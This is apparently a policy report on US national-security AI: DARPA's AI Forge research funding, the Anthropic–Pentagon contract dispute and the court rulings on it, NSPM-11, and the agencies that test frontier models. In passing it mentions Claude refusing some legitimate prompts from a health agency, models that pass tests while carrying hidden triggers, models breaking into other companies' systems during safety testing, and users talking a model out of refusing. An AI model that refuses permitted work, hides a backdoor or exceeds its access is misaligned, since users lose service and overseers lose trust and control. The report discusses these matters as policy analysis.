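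In June, DARPA expected projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and to last up to a year. But the first funding cycle capped each twelve-month project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. Computing and model credits were additional and had no fixed limit. Each university could submit one proposal on one challenge, and its lead researchers had to be American citizens or permanent residents. Foreign researchers without permanent residency could take part in lesser roles if they passed a government check.

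DARPA anticipated "several" awards a year. Even ten awards would leave more than 90% of the 129 institutions on the forum's list without one, and would not cover all fifteen challenges.

The public does not yet know what the first cycle funded. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* lists the cycle as closed, but the platform's public pages list no winners or active projects. Universities that lost or did not apply can apply to later calls, which the forum expects to issue about every six months.

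GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle, down from fifteen, and adds AI assurance as a fourth area. That area includes checking scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts, a problem DARPA had previously placed under interpretability. Poisoned training data no longer has its own challenge, although it could fit under a broader one about keeping AI secure after an attack. CAISI is still a partner under its new name, CAISSI, and its reorganisation has had no other visible effect on the programme.

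Frequent revision keeps the agenda current but is awkward for researchers. The agenda will change at least once during a twelve-month award. If the new version omits a team's problem, the team may have good early results but no obvious source of money to continue.

### Would companies do this work anyway?

DARPA justifies the programme by arguing that companies underinvest in these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial return. Military systems may have to work in life-or-death situations, act faster than people can supervise, connect to old equipment and meet strict certification standards. Marge said in August 2026 that "the market will not solve this organically". In his view, companies have the computing power but a narrow focus, while universities have broad interests but too little computing power.

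The argument is convincing for needs that few other customers share, such as certifying a model for use in a weapon or defending it against a foreign military that probes it for months. It is weaker for poisoned data and agents that fail after many steps, because banks and hospitals have those problems too and the leading AI companies already research them. DARPA gives no figures for what the companies spend, so it is hard to tell how large the gap is.

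Independence is a better reason for public funding. A company has limited incentive to pay outsiders to develop and publish methods that expose faults in its product. Publicly funded university teams could develop such methods and release them under open-source licences, if they have enough access to the models.

That access is uncertain. The first cycle offered cloud services but did not support teams that wanted to host a company's model themselves. Ordinary model credits let researchers query a model but not inspect its internal activity, which they need to do for the causal tests described earlier. Unless the companies grant deeper access, teams working on those tests will have to rent computers and use models whose weights are public. Their methods might then need further work before they apply to the models the Pentagon buys.

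### One-year projects and faster adoption

An AI Forge team can receive $1.5 million plus computing, not far below the contract of about $2 million a year that DARPA gave one team in its Explainable AI programme. The AI Forge team has one year instead of four, which is less time than most doctoral projects take. That is enough to build a benchmark or try an existing method on a larger model, but probably too short to establish a causal science of how models behave.

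DARPA describes AI Forge's challenges as foundational but has given researchers a schedule better suited to engineering. The history of Strategic Computing suggests that deadlines help most when a technology is nearly ready. DARPA can reasonably answer that a four-year project might produce tools for models that nobody uses any more, as some of its earlier work did.

The companies' role in writing the agenda is useful because they know how their models fail and will have to adopt any solution that requires changes to training. However, DARPA invites them to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI, which could include the tests that agencies use to decide whether to buy their products. A company might favour research on faults it can fix cheaply over research on faults that would delay a sale. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders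 cannot easily check without knowing which companies took part and what each one asked for.

Finally, the agencies want the research to speed up the use of AI. DARPA calls it a hypothesis that industry and government will adopt AI faster if rivals share early research on these problems, while NSF calls the same idea a principle. Because of this aim, DARPA has already settled one question in the agenda, which is whether systems should go on learning from new data after deployment. An enemy could gradually corrupt such a system by feeding it misleading data, but DARPA starts from the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make it secure. A team could still find that no defence is good enough, but the challenge does not ask researchers to work out when the military should avoid continual learning altogether.

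Other parts of the agenda could slow the adoption of systems that are not ready. DARPA wants robustness benchmarks credible enough to support certification decisions, and an official could reject a system because of a bad result.

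## Contract terms and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon can also use its purchases to change the safety rules companies set for their models. Developers usually sell a model with a usage policy that lists prohibited uses, and a large customer can ask for fewer prohibitions. It can also insist on approving updates, forbid the developer from switching the model off, and threaten to end the contract if the developer objects. The threat works best when a rival is ready to sell a similar model on less restrictive terms.

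### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to have software pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video, which analysts had been doing by eye. Google supplied some of the AI. More than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and a few resigned. That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms.

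Google's employees had changed what their company would sell, but the Pentagon could still buy it elsewhere. Palantir and other companies took over the project, which grew into the Maven Smart System.

Companies later loosened their limits. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

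### What Anthropic sold to the Pentagon

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted military work but kept some limits on it. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received agreements with the same maximum value that summer.

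The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what Anthropic sold and the dispute that followed. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, and requires customers to accept a usage policy.

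Claude Gov had weaker protections. Its monitoring software gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. The Pentagon's usage policy was also looser than the public one, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning attacks an AI carries out without a person in control.

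Both bans were written rules that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and the company could not see how the military used Claude. If an officer had connected Claude Gov to an armed drone, Anthropic could have complained or gone to court only if somebody had told it.

Training is different, because it can make a model refuse a request even if the contract allows it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The episode gave the Pentagon an example of a model failing a government user because of its developer's caution, though nobody had acted in bad faith.

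### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told the company to replace its restrictions with a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy required similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

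Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees DARPA. Amodei supported the weapons ban because he thought Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He supported the surveillance ban partly because legislators had written the law before AI changed what was possible. Agencies can, for example, buy some records about Americans from commercial data brokers without a warrant. A model could combine millions of these records into personal profiles that no team of analysts would have time to compile. A clause allowing all lawful uses would therefore allow uses that legislators had not foreseen.

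Michael complained that in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officers could call the company to ask for an exception to a ban. This would work poorly for a commander who needs an answer in minutes.

An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

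On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. This is a finding that a supplier endangers national-security systems, and it can bar the supplier from defence work. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the bans by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it with goods and services. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that the government could not do without it.

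Anthropic refused on 26 February and again offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

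Hegseth's order threatened Anthropic much more than the loss of a $200 million agreement did, because many of the company's customers and partners also work for the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Michael nevertheless kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

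### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the measures against Anthropic, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but said it shared Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI planned to protect them by running its models only in the cloud, keeping its own safety software in place and involving employees with security clearances.

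The contract language that OpenAI published barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This was weaker than a ban, and the limit could shrink if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence saying that the models would not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans.

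OpenAI may have obtained stronger protection than Anthropic had in one respect, because safety software run by the developer can block a request, which Anthropic's clauses could not do. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a message to his staff, but he was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business. Without the full contract and evidence of what the software blocks, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's protection is stronger.

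OpenAI's deal showed other developers that the Pentagon could quickly replace a reluctant supplier. Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

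| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation that began in Congress in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Main risk at issue | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
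| Latest ruling | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

The San Francisco case also covered Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending both orders and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges accepted that Anthropic could suffer financially, but called this a "relatively contained" harm to one company. They gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that, under the two rulings combined, Anthropic could not sign new defence contracts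 but could keep its contracts with agencies outside the Pentagon.

### The August judgment

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance", and the memorandum behind the designation described its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. She also found that officials had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond before they acted.

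The § 3252 designation also failed on the wording of the law. Congress had been worried about hidden sabotage, while Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. Hegseth had skipped required steps too. He did not explain why a milder measure would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of the under secretary for intelligence, as Pentagon regulations require. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

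Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The model does not change by itself, and a new version must pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud providers before it replaces the old one. The government offered no evidence against this. It stopped relying on the danger of a sudden shut-off and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

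That fear has some technical basis. The Justice Department's lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot examine them as it would hardware. IARPA's TrojAI programme had shown how a model can pass ordinary tests and still contain a hidden trigger. But these problems apply to every large model the Pentagon buys. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

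The government's conduct weakened its argument about trust. In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the press reported that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. An agency could reasonably take a risk for a tool it badly needs, but that reason is less convincing when the agency believes the company supplying the tool might sabotage its systems.

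The designation could also make the military less safe if suppliers learned to keep quiet. In his memorandum, Michael treated an executive's question about an operation as a reason for distrust. A supplier that notices the military using its model for a task the model does badly might now hesitate to ask about it. Industry groups told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work on AI warned that the designation would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

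### The September ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a company can be a supply-chain risk under the 2018 law without any hostile motive. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority focused on future versions, reasoning that even if Anthropic cannot access an installed model, it shapes each new one through training, and the Pentagon cannot use an old model forever. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also accepted that Hegseth needed a clean break because examining every contractor's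 use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain.

This is the best version of the Pentagon's security argument, because it does not depend on a secret switch or a treacherous supplier. But it could apply to almost any developer of frontier models, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. It also has little to do with the two disputed clauses, which could not make Claude refuse anything. Removing them would have changed Anthropic's contractual rights, but the Pentagon would still have depended on how the company trained Claude.

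The judges also disagreed with Lin about why the Pentagon had acted. They agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but concluded that Hegseth had excluded the company because it refused a contract term. They rejected Anthropic's complaint about the lack of notice, partly because the company had since put its case to Hegseth and lost. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower § 3252.

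Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that because "manipulate" appears in the 2018 law among words such as "sabotage", it should cover only deliberate deception. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to reach a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and receiving a designation.

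On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In San Francisco, the government had appealed against the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Observers expected the government to contest the August judgment too.

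Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or whether the kind of surveillance Amodei described would be legal. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts did not have to decide whether the government could use it to make a developer supply a model without its limits. Both sides accepted throughout that the Pentagon may buy from someone else.

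### NSPM-11

While the cases were in progress, the White House made the Pentagon's position general policy in NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on military and intelligence AI. It replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden, whose accompanying framework banned some uses of AI and required extra safeguards for others.

Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that two of the memo's clauses respond fairly directly to the dispute. One bars companies from disabling, degrading or materially changing a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. The other requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology.

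The shut-off clause would have changed little for Anthropic on Claude Gov, since the company already had no access to installed models. It matters more where a developer runs the model in its own cloud and can change it overnight. A military user has a good safety reason to want control over such changes. If a planning tool passes months of tests and its developer then installs an update that makes it faster but worse at reading maps, the test results no longer describe the tool officers are using.

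But the developer may also be the first to discover a dangerous fault. If it learns that hidden text in a document can make the model leak secrets, it has to wait for approval before it installs a fix or switches the model off. The wait would do little harm if the agency could approve urgent fixes within hours, but a wait of weeks would leave the agency's own users exposed. The clause will therefore improve safety only if the government has staff who can judge a fix quickly.

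The clause on ending contracts may influence developers more than the supply-chain designation did. It relies on the government's ordinary power to choose its suppliers, which Anthropic does not dispute and Lin expressly preserved. A company that wants to keep its defence business now has a reason to drop a limit on the use of its models before negotiations begin, and the public may never learn that it considered one. The clause's effect will depend largely on how agencies interpret "repeatedly", and whether they count a warning that a model is unfit for a task as an attempt to limit its use.

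Other parts of NSPM-11 are less one-sided. It bars unlawful domestic surveillance, makes commanders and agency leaders accountable for how they use AI, and moves much of the testing from a civilian body to the security agencies. It also requires the Pentagon to revise its policy on autonomous weapons within ninety days. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's memorandum than the White House admits, but he doubts whether this administration will respect its own limits.

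### Who should set the limits

The first argument for the Pentagon's position is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a budget or change the law, but neither chooses Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". A company's limits on military use might also change with its owners, its staff or public opinion, as Google's did after 2018.

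Contract restrictions are also difficult to apply in practice, because someone has to decide what "mass surveillance" or "autonomous" means in a particular case. If the company decides, it gains influence over operations it may know little about. If the Pentagon has eight suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, officers need to know which model they are using before they know what they may do with it. A single rule set by law would be simpler and apply to every supplier.

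Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its models fail. A developer may notice a model's rare but catastrophic mistakes long before a military user does, especially if the military uses are secret and nobody reports failures to the developer. A manufacturer may likewise refuse to certify a truck for a load it has not tested, even if the buyer is an army and the load is legal. The law cannot make a model reliable, and Pentagon policy does not prohibit every autonomous weapon.

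Declining to sell is also much weaker than a veto, because the Pentagon can use another model or build its own, and Anthropic offered to help with the transition. This argument is weaker when a few companies make all the best models, or when contractors have already built one of them into larger systems. It is still a strong objection to the designation, which penalized Anthropic as well as replacing it.

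Anthropic's technical knowledge supports its ban on autonomous weapons better than its other ban, because its objection to those weapons is mostly a claim about reliability, which the two sides could test. They could agree on a task, a maximum error rate and realistic trials, and Anthropic could lift the ban for that task if the model passed. Amodei said in February that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making such systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

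Tests could not settle the argument about surveillance, because it is about how much privacy citizens should have, and Anthropic's engineers have no special authority on that question. A model that profiled millions of Americans without error would be more worrying than one that made mistakes. Anthropic may still refuse to sell for that purpose, as any business may refuse a job it thinks wrong, but a rival can take the work. Vinh Nguyen, a former head of responsible AI at the NSA, wants Congress to write the limits into law. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it bought.

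## Which agencies test frontier models

The government can also influence a model by testing it before release. Until 2026, a small civilian office in the Commerce Department did most of this testing. In June 2026, an executive order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models are good enough at hacking to need an early review. The civilian office still tests models, but it has stopped publishing the results, and its staff reportedly now answer informally to the White House.

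### A civilian office inside the standards institute

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. NIST has no power to regulate AI companies, so the institute needed developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

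The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements had no provision for transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". But the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept testing central to the office's work and gave it a national security purpose. CAISI would lead "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous abilities, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also check foreign models for backdoors and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology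 abroad.

Loss of control does not fit easily into that list, because it is hard to demonstrate before it happens. The word "unclassified" also left others free to run classified tests. Under the statement, CAISI was to coordinate with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, so the security agencies already had a part in testing, and the argument in 2026 was over who would lead it.

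### The "knife fight" of May 2026

The argument started over Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking skills had alarmed officials in the spring. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan to make the Pentagon safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments. The next day, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that CAISI's testing announcements then disappeared from NIST's website.

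A source told Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku that the dispute between Commerce officials and national security aides was a "knife fight" (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). Lawfare's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* reports that the national cyber director, a White House official, had proposed a new evaluation centre in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials opposed it.

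In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that the NSA had to see the most capable hacking tools early and that the Commerce Department should also have a role.

A draft executive order would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to examine new models. President Trump postponed it hours before he was due to sign it, CyberScoop reported. The order he eventually signed cut the period to 30 days and did not create a new intelligence centre. But it gave the NSA the power to decide which models the review would cover.

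### What Executive Order 14409 assigned

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to build a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme for early access to the strongest models.

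Under the scheme, a developer asks the government whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The 30 days therefore end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

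The Commerce Department has a minor role. The three agencies consult it, through NIST, when they design the benchmark and the scheme, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it about a particular model. The order does not mention CAISI.

| Task | Who leads | Whom they consult | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the hacking benchmark and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National cyber director, the president's science adviser, NIST | Neither; the agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
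| Decide whether a model is covered | NSA director | National cyber director, science adviser, CISA, other Pentagon officials | No duty to publish |
| Design the early-access scheme | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National cyber director, science adviser, NIST | The order; the finished framework is unpublished |
| Run a clearing house for software flaws | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA | The order does not say |
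| Write test methods for military and intelligence AI (NSPM-11) | NSA, for the Pentagon, and the director of national intelligence | Science adviser and national cyber director review the drafts | Publication "where appropriate" |
| Run unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks | CAISI | Pentagon, Energy Department, Homeland Security, intelligence agencies | Some results until June 2026; some work on methods since |

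The NSA formally shares leadership of the benchmark with CISA and the Treasury, but it is by far the best equipped of the three to build one. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes CISA as "in tatters". CISA now has a third fewer staff, and the administration has pushed out almost every top career official. The Treasury's main task is the clearing house, which is supposed to confirm software flaws found by AI and get the repairs to users. As of July, the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearing house, according to the Congressional Research Service.

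The order covers less than Biden's did. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety (such as making models follow human values) to AI security (protecting systems from attack). A model that cannot hack but is dangerous in another way would not meet the order's definition of a covered model.

The order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used a different power to put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). They were available again on 1 July, but by then OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials approved GPT-5.6's first users one by one, according to Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report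 for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. An analyst at Georgetown University's CSET told Gao that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House believes a model is a security risk.

### Test methods for military and intelligence AI

Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, which covers a later stage than the order: the use of AI by military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing such systems. The methods must include ways to check that a highly secure system meets its requirements and continues to meet them in service.

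The memorandum also gives the same agencies places and partners for testing. Officials had 90 days to plan more computing power for national security, including a test range for AI. The NSA's AI Security Center must partner with willing companies to help protect their models from theft. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system as an enemy would.

Besides hacking tests, NSPM-11 calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Civilian safety researchers have similar aims, but the memorandum applies them to systems that carry out government missions, and it gives no task to the Commerce Department or NIST. If the NSA's methods are good and the agencies decide to publish them, a hospital or a power company could use them too.

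### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* published Amrith Ramkumar's story "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". Citing unnamed sources, Ramkumar reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new executive order. They did so because of a growing fear that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to go on testing internally. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. Gil (2026) summarises the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

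The instruction is not public, so the account of how it came about depends on the Journal's sources. Later events support them. An Associated Press story in November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also found that the office had stopped publishing its research. By then the agencies had finished the framework that the order called for, so the pause had outlasted the most obvious reason for it.

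The halt apparently doesn't cover everything. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the office asked on 24 November for public comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, for instance in planning an attack. Outsiders can still comment on how the office thinks such tests should work, but they no longer learn how particular models did.

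Some of the lost reports were useful to the United States in the AI competition. CAISI's evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025 and May 2026, described serious security weaknesses in the models. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued that such reports help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed, but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside it and publish "to the extent possible".

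### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with about a dozen companies. They had no plans to release it to anyone else, according to sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) later reported that the companies could not scan or photograph the document and have had to rely largely on memory.

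Leaks show some of what the framework leaves out. Gao reported that officials told the companies the framework would not, for now, cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Axios found that it contains no process for companies to tell the public about real incidents that an advanced model causes before its release. This was already a practical problem, because by early August OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that one of their models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

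Secrecy also affects competition between companies. A developer that helped edit the draft knows roughly what the government will ask for, while a smaller one has to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* raised this problem before the meeting. Nolan reports that critics worry the government may be deciding which companies get a head start.

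The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But in early November Cairncross's office declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

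Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer could train its model to do well or badly on questions it had seen. The case for hiding the framework's ordinary rules seems weaker. They are meant to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and how to apply, and the order does not require the government to keep them secret.

### The Super Intelligence Force and CAISI's new name

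In autumn 2026 an executive order required agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (Dinner 2026, *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*). This is probably why CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The *Washington Examiner* reported that on 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is separate from the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office.

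The force puts an intelligence official in charge of the administration's work on AI, which was part of the national cyber director's proposal in May. It is unclear whether the force will test models. When the Associated Press asked about CAISSI, the White House replied that Trump had formally established the force, but it did not answer the specific questions.

Control of CAISSI moved closer to the White House at about the same time. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would go to work there under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. If so, White House officials already had a say in running CAISI when it stopped publishing in June.

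In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts are consistent, but both rely on unnamed sources and neither describes a formal transfer. CAISSI remains part of the Commerce Department.

CAISSI is weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. NIST's head now also runs the centre. Some people hope that a closer connection to the president will bring CAISSI more money and attention. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the technology industry.

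### One model, two dangers

A hypothetical model illustrates how these arrangements might work. Its developer plans to release it to selected banks and utilities on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. The model is very good at finding unknown flaws in the software that controls water pumps and at writing attacks that exploit those flaws. It can also coach an untrained person through laboratory work that would help make a dangerous virus.

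The government has a clear process for handling the hacking ability. The developer asks whether the model is covered, and the NSA runs its benchmark. If the threshold is 60 points and the model scores 70, the NSA's director consults the other offices and designates the model, and the developer gives the government access from 30 January. The NSA studies what a foreign military could do with the model, while CISA works out which civilian systems are exposed. The Treasury's clearing house receives reports of the flaws in the pumps, so that utilities can repair the pumps before the model is released to the public.

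CAISSI could test the same ability, since cybersecurity is in its remit and the developer may have an agreement with it. The developer's engineers would then have to support two sets of tests, which might produce different results. If CAISSI found the model moderately dangerous and the NSA found it very dangerous, the developer could not compare the tests, because one of them is secret. Some duplication is useful because a second team may catch the first one's mistakes, but only if the teams can see each other's results. The order doesn't require the NSA to show its results to CAISSI.

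The order doesn't assign any agency to examine the virus case. CAISSI is the obvious office to do it, and it can ask specialists in the Energy Department or Homeland Security for help. If it finds on 20 February that a user can easily talk the model out of refusing, it can warn the developer and the White House, but it has no power to delay the release and for now cannot publish a warning. The developer might fix the problem anyway, especially after what happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

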